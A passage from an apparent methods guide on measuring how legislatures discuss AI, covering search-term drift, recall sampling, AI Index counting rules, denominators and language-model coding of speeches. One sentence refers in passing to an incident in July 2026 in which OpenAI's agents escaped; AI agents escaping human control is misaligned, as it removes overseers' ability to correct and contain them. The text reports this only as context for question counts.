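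Many parliaments offer no such service. Malta's parliament publishes answered questions only in Maltese, as PDF or Word files, according to *LLMs and Knowledge Discovery in Low-Resource Language Parliamentary Corpora* (Azzopardi, 2025). Every night, Azzopardi's program uses an automated browser to copy new questions from the parliament's website, and a language model translates them into English. Searching the English text for AI terms therefore depends on the model having translated those terms consistently.

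Parliamentary websites can also go offline. The site of Romania's lower house was down from 12 February to 18 March 2025, and the parliament did not reply when Blahuš and Mikušek asked about it. A study that tried to collect Romanian debates during the outage should record the period as missing, because a zero would suggest that nobody mentioned AI. The same log of gaps should include any known blocks on questions.

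The next step is to attach a speaker, party, office and date to each text. The Irish record spelled names inconsistently, so Herzog and Mikhaylov compared every name in the transcripts with every name in the official members' database and paired those that shared the longest run of letters. Automatic methods do worse on older scans. In ParlaTalk's German data, which go back to 1949, 80,803 speaker names occur only once. The program looks for a name at the start of a line, followed by a colon, so it recorded one speaker as "Aha! – Klaus Brandner [SPD]" after a heckle ran into the next line. Such errors inflate the count of different members who raise AI.

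The data should record the party and office each speaker held on the day, as in Chueri and Törnberg's study. Feryal Clark, who answered for the science department in February 2025, had been an opposition MP until the general election of July 2024. A single label for her would misclassify either her opposition questions or her ministerial answers. For US hearings, the right date is the day of the hearing, which GovInfo records separately from the publication date.

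Researchers then have to decide what counts as one text. On 4 November 2026 John Whitby, a Labour MP, asked the education department three questions about advisers for young people leaving care, and the minister answered them all on 13 November. These are three questions but only one occasion on which a member raised the subject. The simplest approach is to keep each question as its own row, linked to its answer, and add a code for questions that the same member submitted on the same day under the same heading. Speeches raise the opposite problem, since a forty-minute speech may mention AI once. Kuzman Pungeršek, Rupnik and colleagues (2026) deal with this in *Supercharging Agenda Setting Research* by publishing ParlaMint speeches both whole and split into sentences.

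Much of what people say in a parliament has no policy content. Chueri and Törnberg left out procedural remarks and everything the chair said. Kuzman Pungeršek and colleagues sorted speeches into 21 policy topics and added a label, "Other", for meeting logistics, personal stories and arguments between members. It was the most common label in their Bosnian test data. Removing this material changes AI's share of the total. If 100 of 10,000 speeches are about AI, the share is 1 per cent, but it rises to 1.7 per cent if the researcher removes 4,000 procedural ones. Applying the same rule to every year and country matters more than which rule the researcher chooses.

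Duplicates can distort results even more. ParlaTalk's Irish corpus had 41 million words in 2023, 121 million in 2024 and 45 million in 2025. Blahuš and Mikušek attribute the 2024 jump to duplicate documents, which have since been removed. Belgium's upper house publishes each speech with a translation, so a search in both French and Dutch finds the same speech twice. Researchers should remove duplicates by record number rather than by matching text, because British MPs often send an identical question to several departments, and each copy is a real question.

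### Choosing search terms

Martin's team read five years of Irish questions by hand. The Irish parliament published 51,870 questions and replies in 2023 alone, according to *Oireachtas debates a year in review* (Houses of the Oireachtas, 2024), so a similar study today could have more than twice as many to read as Martin's did. Most researchers therefore start by searching for a list of terms. None of the obvious terms for AI works well alone.

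The abbreviation "AI" is the most useful search term and the most awkward. A search for the two letters anywhere in a text also matches words such as "said" and "chair". A search for the whole word, ignoring capitals, returns false matches in Italian, where "ai" means "to the", and in French, where it means "have". Searching for the whole word in capitals removes most false matches but misses "GenAI" and "A.I.". In English-language questions about farming, "AI" can still stand for avian influenza or artificial insemination. French and Spanish speakers abbreviate artificial intelligence as "IA", and German speakers as "KI".

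"Algorithm" is a poor substitute for "artificial intelligence" as a search term. In August 2020 England's exam regulator used a statistical formula to adjust A-level grades after exams were cancelled because of the pandemic, and the row over the results made "algorithm" a political word. The formula was not AI by most definitions, but a keyword list containing "algorithm" would show a surge of interest in AI that autumn.

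The phrase "AI safety" stopped being a reliable search term in February 2025, when the UK government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Routine references to the institute no longer contained the phrase, so a count of "AI safety" could fall even if members were as concerned about safety as before.

A search list with only current terms would miss earlier questions such as the one in February 2023 about "human-level machine learning systems". "Frontier AI", meaning the most capable models, was rare in Parliament before the government prepared for the 2023 Bletchley summit. "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) and "superintelligence" were also uncommon.

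Members can also ask about AI without using a general term for it, by naming ChatGPT or Grok, or by referring to deepfakes, facial recognition or driverless cars. Searches for product names also return false matches, since Claude is also a first name. Whether facial recognition belongs in a study of AI risk depends on the study's definition, and researchers should settle that definition before they see how it affects the results.

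Because every search term fails in some way, Chueri and Törnberg used a deliberately broad list in each language and removed irrelevant speeches afterwards. They reasoned that a later step cannot recover speeches that the search missed. A two-step search can also find examples of a rare subject. Kuzman Pungeršek and colleagues had only 145 speeches about public lands in a sample of 34,800. They searched English translations of the ParlaMint debates for terms such as "national park" and "grazing", had a language model check the matches, and found another 779.

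### How a fixed list can create a trend

It seems fair to use the same list for every year, but the language changes even if the list does not. Suppose that members ask 200 questions about AI risk in 2018 and 200 in 2026. One researcher searches with terms chosen in 2018, and another with terms chosen in 2026:

| | 2018 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Actual questions about AI risk | 200 | 200 |
| Found with the 2018 list | 180 | 120 |
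| Found with the 2026 list | 100 | 180 |

The first researcher would report that interest had fallen by a third, and the second that it had risen by 80 per cent, when it had not changed. The second error is more likely in practice, because people tend to start studies of AI when the subject is prominent and to list the words they currently hear.

Herzog and Mikhaylov found the same effect when they used a statistical model to place Irish finance ministers on a policy scale according to the words in their budget speeches from 1922 onwards. The estimated positions clustered by period, which they took as a sign of "concept drift", a gradual change in what the scale was measuring. They warned that it might be impossible to compare positions over such a long time.

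A search should find the same share of the relevant texts each year (constant recall), so the list of search terms has to change as people's vocabulary does. To update the list, a researcher can read a random sample of texts from each year and add the words people used for AI at the time. The researcher should then run the whole updated list on every year, including the earliest, and count each text once however many terms it contains. Searching for a term only from 2023 onwards would itself produce a jump in the 2023 count.

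The results from the old list of search terms are worth publishing next to the new ones. If the new list finds 10 per cent more texts in 2019 and 60 per cent more in 2025, readers can see how much of the increase over time depends on the added terms. Old terms should stay on the list even when nobody uses them any more. If a term produces too many false matches in one year, researchers should check its results a second time in every year rather than drop it from that year alone.

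Semantic search can find relevant texts that don't contain the exact words of a query. It converts each text into a long list of numbers, arranged so that texts with similar meanings have similar numbers, and returns those closest to the query. The British government uses it in a tool for officials that covers written questions from 2014 and Hansard from 2020. DSIT's *Parlex* (2025), the science department's public description of the tool, says one reason for building it was that keyword searches "often miss conceptually related content", but also lists missed content among the risks of semantic search. The method ranks texts by similarity, so someone still has to choose a cutoff for relevance, and changing the model can alter the ranking. Semantic search is safer for finding missing search terms than for defining the corpus.

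### A test of one search tool

Published comparisons of search methods on parliamentary records are rare. The Office for National Statistics (ONS), Britain's statistics agency, made one in 2024, when it tested a tool for finding references to itself. The tool, described in ONS Data Science Campus' *ParliAI*, copies new material every day from TheyWorkForYou, a website run by the charity mySociety that republishes the proceedings of all the UK's legislatures. It keeps contributions that contain "ONS" or "Office for National Statistics" and passes them to a language model, which picks out the relevant sentences word for word.

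Over two weeks in April 2024, ONS staff compared the tool with their earlier approach of monitoring largely by hand or through outside suppliers.

| | ParliAI | Earlier approach |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant share of written questions found | 100% | 7% |
| Relevant share of oral contributions found | 100% | 13% |
| Questions missed that the other method found | 1 | 3 |
| Oral contributions missed that the other method found | 1 | 7 |

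The difference in precision is so large that it probably reflects a real improvement. However, the ONS did not publish how many items each method returned, and 100 per cent of eight questions would be much weaker evidence than 100 per cent of eighty. The people who received the reports judged relevance, and the ONS does not state whether they knew which method had found each item. Two weeks is also too short to show whether the tool still works when vocabulary changes.

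The recall figures count only items that one method found and the other missed, so they exclude any that both missed. If the ONS had published the number found by both, readers could estimate how many both missed by multiplying the two methods' counts of unique finds and dividing by the number both found. The methods found seven and one unique oral contributions, so if both had found another 14, the estimate would be 7 × 1 ÷ 14, or half a contribution. This assumes that the methods miss items independently, which is doubtful if unusual wording causes both to miss the same item.

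The test is also weak evidence of how well such a tool would find texts about AI. Few people discuss the ONS without using its name or abbreviation. The language model receives only contributions that contain one of those terms, so it can improve the tool's precision but not the recall of the initial search. A version for AI that searched for "AI" and "artificial intelligence" would miss a question that mentioned only Grok, however good the model was.

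### Checking what the search missed

Precision is easy to measure because the researcher can read what the search returned. To measure recall, someone has to read a random sample of what the search left out, and that sample needs to be large. In Chueri and Törnberg's study, the lists picked out 19,411 of 1,514,950 speeches, and 5,317 of those were about AI and work. The sample for measuring recall would have to come from the remaining 1,495,539.

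Suppose a researcher reads 3,000 of the remaining speeches at random and finds nothing about AI and work. The search may still have missed many relevant speeches. If one in every thousand were relevant, the chance of finding none in 3,000 would be 0.999 multiplied by itself 3,000 times, or about 5 per cent. If two in every thousand were relevant, the chance would be only about one in 400.

By convention, researchers reject any rate that would produce an empty sample less than 5 per cent of the time, which gives an upper limit at 95 per cent confidence. For a sample of *n* texts, the limit is the rate *p* at which (1 − *p*)ⁿ equals 0.05. When *p* is small, (1 − *p*)ⁿ is very close to *e*⁻ⁿᵖ, and *e*⁻³ is about 0.05, so *np* is about 3 and the limit is about 3/*n*. An empty sample therefore rules out any rate at which the researcher would have expected to find more than about three relevant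 texts.

For a sample of 3,000 speeches with none relevant, the limit is 3 ÷ 3,000, or 0.1 per cent. Across all 1,495,539 speeches, that is about 1,500 missed, more than a quarter of the 5,317 that the study found. Recall could then be as low as 78 per cent. This is the worst case consistent with the sample, and the true number missed could be close to zero. Claiming that the search found at least 95 per cent of the relevant speeches would require a sample of about 16,000 with none relevant. A single relevant speech among the 3,000 would raise the limit to about 4.7/*n*, or nearly 2,400 missed speeches.

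Chueri and Törnberg report that a language model recognised relevant speeches with 95.7 per cent recall compared with a human coder, but this figure does not account for speeches the word lists had missed.

Researchers can reduce the reading by sampling most heavily where missed texts are likely. For example, they might read 3,000 of the 50,000 remaining speeches that a semantic search ranks closest to AI. If none is relevant, at most about 50 are likely to be missing from that group. Researchers still need to sample the other 1.4 million separately, because the semantic search may miss the same kinds of texts as the word list.

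The search may also miss more speeches in some parliaments or years than an overall figure suggests. A sample of 3,000 speeches spread evenly across 33 parliaments includes only about 90 from each. Even if none of those 90 is relevant, up to 3.3 per cent of that parliament's remaining speeches could still be relevant. That is higher than the share of speeches about AI in most parliaments. A study that reports a trend should at least check the first and last years separately, with samples large enough to show whether the search missed more in one than in the other.

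## Counting how often AI is raised

The simplest way to use a corpus is to count how often AI comes up each year. The best-known example is a figure in the AI Index, a yearly statistical report from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). Changes to the figure's counting rules over the years have changed its results.

### The AI Index count

Stanford HAI's *The AI Index 2021 Report* (2021) gives the clearest account of the counting rules. Researchers at the McKinsey Global Institute searched the online proceedings of the Canadian, British and American legislatures for "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning". In the Canadian House of Commons, a remark that contained one of the phrases counted once, however often the speaker repeated it. If the same member used the phrase again after someone else had spoken, it counted again. The researchers searched for the two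 phrases separately, so a remark that contained both appears in both totals. They did not search for the abbreviations "AI" and "ML", so a question that mentioned only "AI loss of control" would not have been counted.

The UK count used the same rule as the Canadian one, but the US count used a different rule. Each event in the Congressional Record, such as the reading of a bill, counted once, however many people mentioned AI during it. A debate in which ten members each made one remark about AI would add ten to the Canadian or UK count but only one to the US count.

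Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) covers 73 countries plus Hong Kong and Macao, many more than earlier editions. It reports that mentions of AI in legislative proceedings rose by 21.3 per cent, from 1,557 in 2023 to 1,889 in 2024. The researchers searched each legislature's website for "artificial intelligence" in the local language and counted each session that mentioned it once. A session in which one minister mentioned AI in passing therefore counts as much as a full day's debate on it.

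A study of the British Parliament shows how much this rule can matter. For the University of Helsinki's *Exploring parliamentary AI debates with computational text analysis*, Ajda Pretnar Žagar collected every debate from December 2022 to April 2024 that had AI in its title. These debates contained 501 speeches from 40 sessions, so they could raise a count of remarks by as many as 501 but a count of sessions by only 40.

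A count of sessions that mention AI also cannot rise once AI comes up in every session, however much more members say about it. If a session meant one sitting day of the House of Commons, the highest possible count for 2025 would be 158.

The searches covered different kinds of records in different countries. In the report's appendix, the link for Malta leads to a database of parliamentary questions, and the link for Belgium leads to the parliament of the Brussels region. China's National People's Congress meets once a year and publishes no full proceedings, so the researchers searched only the premier's annual report. Under the session rule, China could presumably score at most one a year.

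The count depends heavily on the method. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024) gave a much higher figure for 2023 than the next edition did.

| | 2024 edition | 2025 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Places covered | 80 | 75 |
| Mentions in 2023 | 2,175 | 1,557 |
| Mentions in 2024 | Not covered | 1,889 |
| UK total since 2016 | 1,490 (to 2023) | 710 (to 2024) |
| Spanish total since 2016 | 886 (to 2023) | 1,200 (to 2024) |

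Comparing the 2023 figure from one edition with the 2024 figure from the next gives a fall of 13 per cent instead of a rise of 21 per cent. The UK's total more than halved under the new method, even though it covered an extra year. Spain's count for earlier years did not change, since its new total of 1,200 is exactly its previous total of 886 plus the 314 mentions in 2024. As a result, Spain replaced the UK at the top of the table. Stanford HAI described the effect of the new method as "minor differences from previous totals", which is hard to reconcile with the UK figures.

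The series appears to have ended there. The policy chapter of Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) has no count of mentions of AI in legislative proceedings. It instead measures attention in the US Congress by the number of witnesses at hearings on AI.

HAI called the count a "barometer of legislative interest", which is fair if interest means only that the subject came up. The count does not record who spoke, whether they saw AI as a threat or an opportunity, or whether they said anything specific. Because it depends on one fixed phrase, it will also understate growth in attention if speakers increasingly say "AI" instead.

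### Choosing a denominator

The AI Index figures are raw totals, which can change because a parliament sat for longer or said more about everything. In the Stanford HAI report for 2021, mentions of AI rose in the US and the UK in 2020 but fell in Canada. The fall could mean that Canadian MPs lost interest in AI or that the pandemic left them less time to discuss it. To find out, a researcher would have to divide the mentions by a measure of parliamentary activity, such as the number of sitting days or the number of remarks on all subjects.

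The choice matters a great deal for written questions in the House of Commons because their number has grown quickly. According to the Hansard Society, MPs submitted 21,858 questions over 69 sitting days between July and December 2024, and 38,037 over 63 sitting days in the same months of 2025. The daily average rose from 317 to 604. Larger staffs and AI drafting tools may be among the reasons.

Suppose 100 of the questions in the first period were about AI, and 200 in the second. The table shows three ways to describe the change.

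| Measure | July–Dec 2024 | July–Dec 2025 | Change | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI questions | 100 | 200 | +100% | How many questions about AI did departments have to answer? |
| AI questions per sitting day | 1.45 | 3.17 | +119% | How often did AI come up while the House was sitting? |
| AI questions as a share of all questions | 0.46% | 0.53% | +15% | How much of MPs' questioning was about AI? |

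All three are correct. A department deciding how many officials it needs to answer AI questions should use the raw count. A researcher who wants to know whether AI has become a higher priority for MPs relative to other subjects should use the share. The share would have stayed the same if MPs had asked 174 AI questions in the second period, so only 26 of the extra 100 represent a shift towards AI.

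The daily rate is the least reliable of the three for written questions. It corrects for the different lengths of the two periods, but recess questions pile up on the sitting days that follow. In October 2025 MPs submitted 9,325 questions, or 777 per sitting day, compared with 604 for the half-year. Even if AI had made up a constant 0.5 per cent of questions, the daily rate of AI questions would have been 29 per cent higher in October than the half-year average. A researcher could easily mistake this for a reaction to the news.

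The starting date also affects the comparison. The July 2024 general election brought in an unusually large number of new MPs, and MPs asked relatively few questions in the new Parliament's first few months, so any comparison that starts then will show a steep rise in questions on almost every subject. Starting in January 2025 would avoid this problem, but a half-year with 95 sitting days and no long summer recess is not a good match for one with 63 sitting days.

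The same effect appears in records outside parliament. *The AI Risk Observatory* (2026) gives both counts and shares for companies' annual reports. The number of reports that mentioned AI risk rose from 28 in 2020 to 643 in 2025, a 23-fold increase. Because the collection also grew, from about 1,000 reports to 1,561, the share rose about 15-fold, from 2.8 to 41.2 per cent. The increase is large by either measure, but the choice of measure would affect the conclusion for a rise as modest as the one in the table above.

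Raw totals can also make two things look related when they have little to do with each other. Stanford HAI plotted each country's mentions of AI against the number of AI laws it had passed since 2016 and found that countries with more mentions generally had more laws. But a parliament that meets often and passes many laws will tend to have high counts of both, whatever its interest in AI. A fairer test would compare the share of sessions that mentioned AI with the share of new laws that dealt with it.

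For speeches, the usual denominator is the number of speeches on all subjects, which Chueri and Törnberg used for 33 parliaments. Counting words instead would give more weight to long speeches. Either is reasonable, but researchers should publish the raw numbers as well as the result so that readers can calculate the alternatives.

### Counting the people who ask

A few MPs ask a large share of all written questions. In the second half of 2025, 524 MPs submitted at least one. According to the Hansard Society, ten MPs submitted 22 per cent of the total and twenty submitted 35 per cent. The top ten averaged more than 800 questions each, or about 13 per sitting day.

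With numbers like these, one person can change a national trend. The Hansard Society found 51 occasions between July 2024 and January 2026 on which a single MP submitted more than 50 questions in a day. If one of those MPs had asked only about AI that day, they would have submitted more than half as many AI questions as the 100 in the example above. The top ten can also lower AI's share by asking more questions about other subjects. If they had doubled their output this way in late 2025, the share would have fallen from 0.53 to 0.43 per cent with no drop in the number of AI questions.

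Researchers can guard against this by counting the different members who asked at least one question about AI (distinct askers). It also helps to count the members who asked about AI for the first time (new askers) and the departments that received at least one such question (departments asked). The hypothetical figures below show how two rises of the same size can differ.

| | July–Dec 2024 | July–Dec 2025, narrow rise | July–Dec 2025, broad rise |
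|---|---|---|---|
| AI questions | 100 | 200 | 200 |
| Distinct askers | 60 | 60 | 130 |
| New askers | Not applicable | 5 | 75 |
| Departments asked | 8 | 7 | 15 |

If much the same group of MPs asked twice as many questions about AI, that narrow rise would not be evidence that the Commons as a whole was paying more attention to it. A broad rise, in which MPs who had not raised AI before put questions to departments that had not had to deal with it, would be.

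Stanford HAI has done a similar count for American regulation. The number of AI-related federal regulations rose from 25 in 2023 to 59 in 2024. The number of agencies issuing them doubled from 21 to 42, so the increase did not come from just one or two agencies.

Counting distinct askers also has a weakness, because members who ask more questions about everything are more likely to ask at least one about AI. In late 2025, Labour MPs who asked any questions submitted an average of 34 each, compared with 124 for MPs from other parties. If every question had a 0.5 per cent chance of being about AI, whoever asked it, a member who asked *n* questions would have a 1 − 0.995ⁿ chance of asking at least one about AI. That is 16 per cent for 34 questions and 46 per cent for 124. MPs from other parties would look almost three times as engaged with AI as Labour MPs, despite being no more interested in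 it.

A researcher can correct for this by drawing the same number of questions at random from each period or party, say 20,000 from each half-year, and counting the members who asked about AI in each sample. Another method is to calculate the share of each member's questions that are about AI and average those shares, which gives every member equal weight. Martin's study of Irish legislators also used a share for each member. But the share for a member who asks only two or three questions can jump from zero to 50 per cent, so a minimum number of questions is sensible.

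New askers are the hardest to count fairly. Everyone is new at the start of a series, so a study needs a year or more of earlier records. An election also replaces experienced members with people who have had no chance to ask. Over time, fewer members are left who have never asked. Suppose 400 MPs have never asked about AI and 60 of them do so in the next six months, a rate of 15 per cent. Two years later, only 150 remain, and 30 of them ask in six months, a rate of 20 per cent. The number of new askers has halved, even though the remaining members are more likely to ask. Researchers should therefore report new askers as a share of the members who had not yet asked.

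The number of departments asked about AI can also mislead, because one MP's office can send the same question to fifteen of them. Counting only departments that received AI questions from at least three different members would exclude most such cases. Researchers also need to group departments by subject so that the count doesn't change just because the government reorganises them, as it did in July 2026.

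Researchers can also check whether a rise is broad by looking at the median member. The Hansard Society did this for questions on all subjects. Between the first and second halves of 2025, the top ten members' share of questions hardly changed, and the median rose from 0.41 to 0.48 questions per sitting day. The Society concluded that this may reflect a broad rise in activity and not just a few prolific members. However, the 17 per cent rise in the median was only half the 34 per cent rise in the total.

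### Spikes and lasting changes

Attention to AI often jumps after an event and then falls back. Pretnar Žagar also counted 1,025 speeches in the British Parliament that mentioned AI between 2015 and July 2022, more than 250 of them in 2018. The University of Helsinki post attributes the spike to a House of Lords committee report on AI and a £1 billion government deal with the AI industry. Many of the speakers mentioned AI only in passing, in lists of new technologies. A study covering 2015 to 2018 would have ended at the peak and might have concluded that MPs and peers were rapidly becoming engaged with AI.

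According to Stanford HAI, the number of witnesses at US congressional hearings on AI rose from 18 in 2022 to 131 in 2023, after ChatGPT came out. In 2025 it was 102, still more than five times the 2022 figure.

Annual averages make the two patterns hard to tell apart. Suppose AI accounts for 0.4 per cent of written questions in a normal month and 1.6 per cent in the month after a summit. If the share then returns to normal, the average for the year is 0.5 per cent, which looks like a rise of a quarter, but the median month is still 0.4 per cent. If the share settles at 0.7 per cent instead, the median after the event will be higher than the median before it. Researchers should therefore plot monthly shares and compare medians, leaving out the first three months or so after the event.

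They also need to allow for any trend that existed before the event. If AI's share was already rising by 0.02 percentage points a month, the average for the six months after an event will be 0.12 points higher than for the six months before it, even if the event had no effect. A common way to separate these effects is to fit an equation to the monthly figures:

*y* = *a* + *bt* + *cS* + *dP*

Here *y* is AI's share of questions in month *t*, and *b* is the existing monthly trend. *S* is 0 before the event and 1 in every month from then on, so *c* estimates the lasting change in level. *P* is 1 for the first three of those months and 0 otherwise, so *d* estimates the temporary spike on top of it. The researcher has to choose the event and the length of the spike before looking at the data, since almost any rise will coincide with some AI news. The equation can test ChatGPT's release in November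 2022 and the Bletchley summit a year later individually, but it can't separate events that are close together, such as a summit and a major product launch in the same month.

A summit or product launch can increase the number of questions that mention AI. Some of these questions are about the event itself, such as who will attend a summit and how much it will cost. Researchers can remove every question that names the summit or product and see whether the increase remains. If it disappears, members were more interested in the event than in AI.

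When an incident happens during or just before a recess, as the escape of OpenAI's agents did in July 2026, AI's share of all questions is a better guide than the number of AI questions, because the backlog of questions from the recess would inflate that number.

Counting distinct askers also helps show whether an incident has a lasting effect on MPs' interest in AI. Suppose 80 MPs ask about AI for the first time in the month after an incident. If 45 of them ask about it again during the following year, without mentioning the incident, it has probably added AI to the subjects they follow. If only five do, most of the 80 were reacting to the news.

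A change in how texts are collected can look like the effect of an event. Pretnar Žagar found that a new topic, the risks of AI, had appeared in British debates by the time of the Bletchley summit, and called this an encouraging shift. The summit may well have caused it, but the rule for selecting speeches also changed. Speeches from 2015 to July 2022 only had to mention AI, while those from December 2022 onwards came from debates with AI in the title. Such debates leave more time to discuss the risks of AI, so the new topic may be partly a result of the new rule. Applying the title rule to the earlier years would show whether it is.

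Sudden falls need the same scrutiny. Mentions of AI by central banks dropped sharply in 2020 from a peak of 1,020 the year before, which Stanford HAI attributed to the pandemic dominating their communications. Other falls appear only because the period being counted has not finished. In its report for 2024, Stanford HAI gave a figure of 48 mentions of AI in US committee reports for the Congress that began in 2023, compared with 74 for the previous one, but warned that the Congress was only halfway through. The final figure for that Congress was 136.

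## Coding depth and risk content with people and language models

Counts measure how often members raise AI. Researchers have to sort texts by content to find out what members say about it, and at least six kinds of computer method can help. John Slinger's question about AI chatbots and political campaigns is a good test of these methods. It belongs at level 4 of the depth scale because it cites evidence.

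### Six methods and one question

Dictionary methods count words from a fixed list. A list of risk words such as "risk", "harm" and "threat" has no match in Slinger's question but does match the minister's vague reply that chatbots "offer both opportunities and risks". The reply would therefore score higher for risk content than the question. Dictionaries are quick to run and anyone can check their results, but other methods had begun to outperform them before language models arrived. A study of British debates, covered in Abercrombie and Batista-Navarro's review, found that programs trained on examples did better than both general word lists and lists made for Parliament.

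A topic model looks for groups of words that tend to occur in the same texts. It treats each text as a mixture of topics, and the researcher names the topics by reading their most typical words. Ruohonen (2023), in *A Text Mining Analysis of Data Protection Politics*, applied one to 1,230 questions from members of the European Parliament, together with the European Commission's answers. Of three algorithms for choosing the number of topics, one suggested about 80, another about 60, and the third gave no useful answer. With 60 to 80 topics, he could not interpret several of them, so he settled on 24. One of these consisted of procedural words, and three subjects took up two topics each.

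A topic model would probably group Slinger's question with others about elections, including any that simply asked for the government's view of AI in elections. Ruohonen noticed that some of the questions he studied were short and naive, often prompted by newspaper headlines, while others examined particular articles of a law. His topics do not separate the two kinds. He also merged each question with its answer. If a researcher did the same here, the minister's remarks about mental health could move Slinger's question towards a health topic.

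Scaling methods place speakers on a line according to how often they use certain words. Some compare each speaker with reference texts the researcher has chosen, and others infer the line from the words alone. Slinger's 59 words are too few to place him, so a researcher would have to combine them with his questions on other subjects. The researcher also has to work out what the line represents. Among AI questions, it might separate members interested in health from those interested in defence and not measure depth.

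Embeddings, the lists of numbers used in semantic search, would probably place Slinger's question very close to Lord Taylor's about political misinformation, even though Lord Taylor's is one level lower in depth because it cites no evidence. Embeddings are useful for finding questions on the same subject, but they are a poor guide to depth.

A supervised classifier learns from texts that people have already coded. Of the 61 studies in Abercrombie and Batista-Navarro's review, 40 used supervised learning. A classifier could learn to recognise depth if it had enough examples, but it may rely on features that tend to accompany depth. Members often introduce evidence with the words "with reference to", so a classifier might treat the phrase as a sign of level 4, even when a member is only referring to an earlier answer. Level 5 questions are also rare, so researchers might have to code thousands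 of questions to find enough for training.

In language-model annotation, a large language model receives written coding instructions and a text, and returns a category. It needs no training examples, and researchers can ask it to quote the words that justify its choice. This is the only one of the six methods that can apply the rules of the depth scale as written, but its accuracy varies by category. *AI as We Describe It* (2025) used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to code public texts about language models in health. On 100 articles that people had also coded, the model had a precision of 0.95 and a recall of 0.80 for whether an article explained how such models generate text. For whether an article disclosed risks, which is closer to the subject here, precision was 0.72 and recall was 0.79.

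Close reading by people remains the best way to discover categories that nobody thought of in advance. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) is based on one researcher's reading of six US Senate hearings on the oversight of AI from 2023 and 2024, with memos on the understandings of AI that participants shared. An assumption that everyone in the room shares is easy to miss with a fixed list of categories. Close reading is too slow for tens of thousands of questions, but it is a good way to prepare the instructions for a larger study.

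### AI and work in 33 parliaments

Chueri and Törnberg used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to classify whether each speech picked out by their word lists connected AI with work, based on the text in its original language. Of the 5,317 speeches that did, 3,076 made the connection directly, for example by mentioning wages or the monitoring of workers. The rest did so through a broader subject such as productivity.

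The model then coded each speech for frames, meaning the aspects of a subject that a speaker puts forward. Chueri and Törnberg used two frames for how speakers presented AI, as a threat to work or as an opportunity, and four for responses: regulation and restriction, enablement and investment, training, and compensation for people who lose out. The model could assign each speech up to two frames of each kind. It had to base each code on an explicit claim in the speech and keep an excerpt as evidence. Its instructions left out the speaker's party family, whether the party was in government, and the study's hypotheses.

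People coded 728 speeches to check the results. The lead coder labelled a main sample of 538. A second person labelled 190 that the researchers had chosen for their difficulty, including borderline cases and rare responses.

| Comparison of model and human coder | Main sample | Difficult sample |
|---|---|---|
| Speeches | 538 | 190 |
| Agreement on whether a speech is about AI and work | 97.8% | 85.8% |
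| Cohen's kappa for the same decision | 0.947 | 0.679 |
| F1 for threat and opportunity | 0.893 | 0.891 |
| F1 for the four responses | 0.878 | 0.828 |

Cohen's kappa adjusts for how often two coders would agree by chance. If *p* is the share of texts on which they agree and *c* is the share on which they would agree by chance, kappa is (*p* − *c*) ÷ (1 − *c*). A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The main sample's figures imply that the coders would have agreed on about 58 per cent of speeches by chance. F1 combines precision and recall into one number, equal to twice their product divided by their sum.

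These scores are good, but they slightly overstate how well the model codes frames, because they cover only speeches that both the person and the model marked as relevant. They also pool all the frames, so common ones dominate. Compensation accounts for only 2.3 per cent of the responses the model found, so the model could code it badly with little effect on the overall F1. The same would be true of level 5 questions. The main sample also averages only 16 speeches per parliament, too few to show whether the model works equally well in Estonian and English.

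Chueri and Törnberg report that AI speeches rose from 1.06 per cent of all speeches in 2023 to 1.70 per cent in 2026. Both percentages include speeches that the word lists picked out but the model later removed as irrelevant, and the 2026 figure covers only January to April. The share of AI speeches that connected AI with work rose from 18.0 to 33.8 per cent. Multiplying the two figures for each year shows that speeches connecting AI with work roughly tripled as a share of all speeches, from about 0.2 to 0.6 per cent.

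Enablement and investment made up 55.2 per cent of the responses, regulation and restriction 21.8 per cent, and training 20.6 per cent. Among speeches with a clear view of AI's effect on work, about nine in ten from the radical left presented it as a threat, while 80 to 86 per cent of those from liberal, conservative, Christian democratic and radical-right parties mentioned opportunity. Social democrats mentioned threat and opportunity at similar rates. Governing parties leaned towards opportunity and investment, and opposition parties towards threat and regulation, even after allowing for party family, country and year.

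None of these figures measures understanding of AI risk. A slogan about robots taking jobs and a careful account of which tasks a model can do would both count as threat frames. The frames also cover only work, so a member who gave a detailed speech about losing control of AI without mentioning jobs would not appear in the results.

Even in speeches about work, the "threat" frame covers different concerns. When Chueri and Törnberg grouped the content of the threat speeches, using embeddings of English summaries, 53.1 per cent concerned lost jobs and income, 19.5 per cent control of workers, 14.8 per cent falling behind in the AI economy, and 12.5 per cent skills gaps. A speaker who worries about falling behind may want more AI sooner, so a rise in threat frames is only partly evidence of growing awareness of AI's dangers. Frames also differ between government and opposition, so a party that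 wins an election may change its frame without learning anything new.

The study's method would transfer well to the depth scale. A researcher could keep the word lists, the blinding and the excerpts, and replace the instructions about frames with instructions about depth.

### An expert literature as a yardstick

Another approach is to list the risks that experts discuss and check how many of them legislators mention. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) does this by comparing reports from AI committees in 18 US states with the AI Risk Repository, a classification of more than 700 risks drawn from 65 documents. It treats the repository as a guide to research on human-computer interaction (HCI), the study of how people use and are affected by computer systems.

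Only explicit statements of risk counted. "Data privacy is important" did not count, but a statement that personal data might leak did. One researcher then matched each risk to the repository's 24 categories.

| Risk | Documents in the repository | State reports |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks, weapons or mass harm | 57% | 13% or 16% |
| AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human ones | 48% | 0% |
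| Loss of human agency and autonomy | 33% | 5% |
| Unfair discrimination | 63% | 61% |
| AI that works worse for some groups than others | 17% | 50% |

Migineishvili and colleagues give 13 per cent for cyberattacks, weapons or mass harm in their text and 16 per cent in their table. The table is probably right, because three of 18 reports is 16.7 per cent and no whole number of reports gives 13 per cent. The gap is large either way. The gap on AI pursuing its own goals is too large to be explained by the small number of reports. If each report had a 48 per cent chance of mentioning the risk, the probability that all 18 would omit it is 0.52 to the power of 18, or about eight in a million.

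The gap does not by itself show that state policymakers understand less than experts. Migineishvili and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is uneven, because the repository consists of literature chosen for its focus on classifying AI risks. Such papers aim to be complete, while a committee report may be only five pages long and serve other purposes, such as recommending training for state employees. They also acknowledge that the repository is not specifically an HCI collection, so "HCI literature" is a loose label for it.

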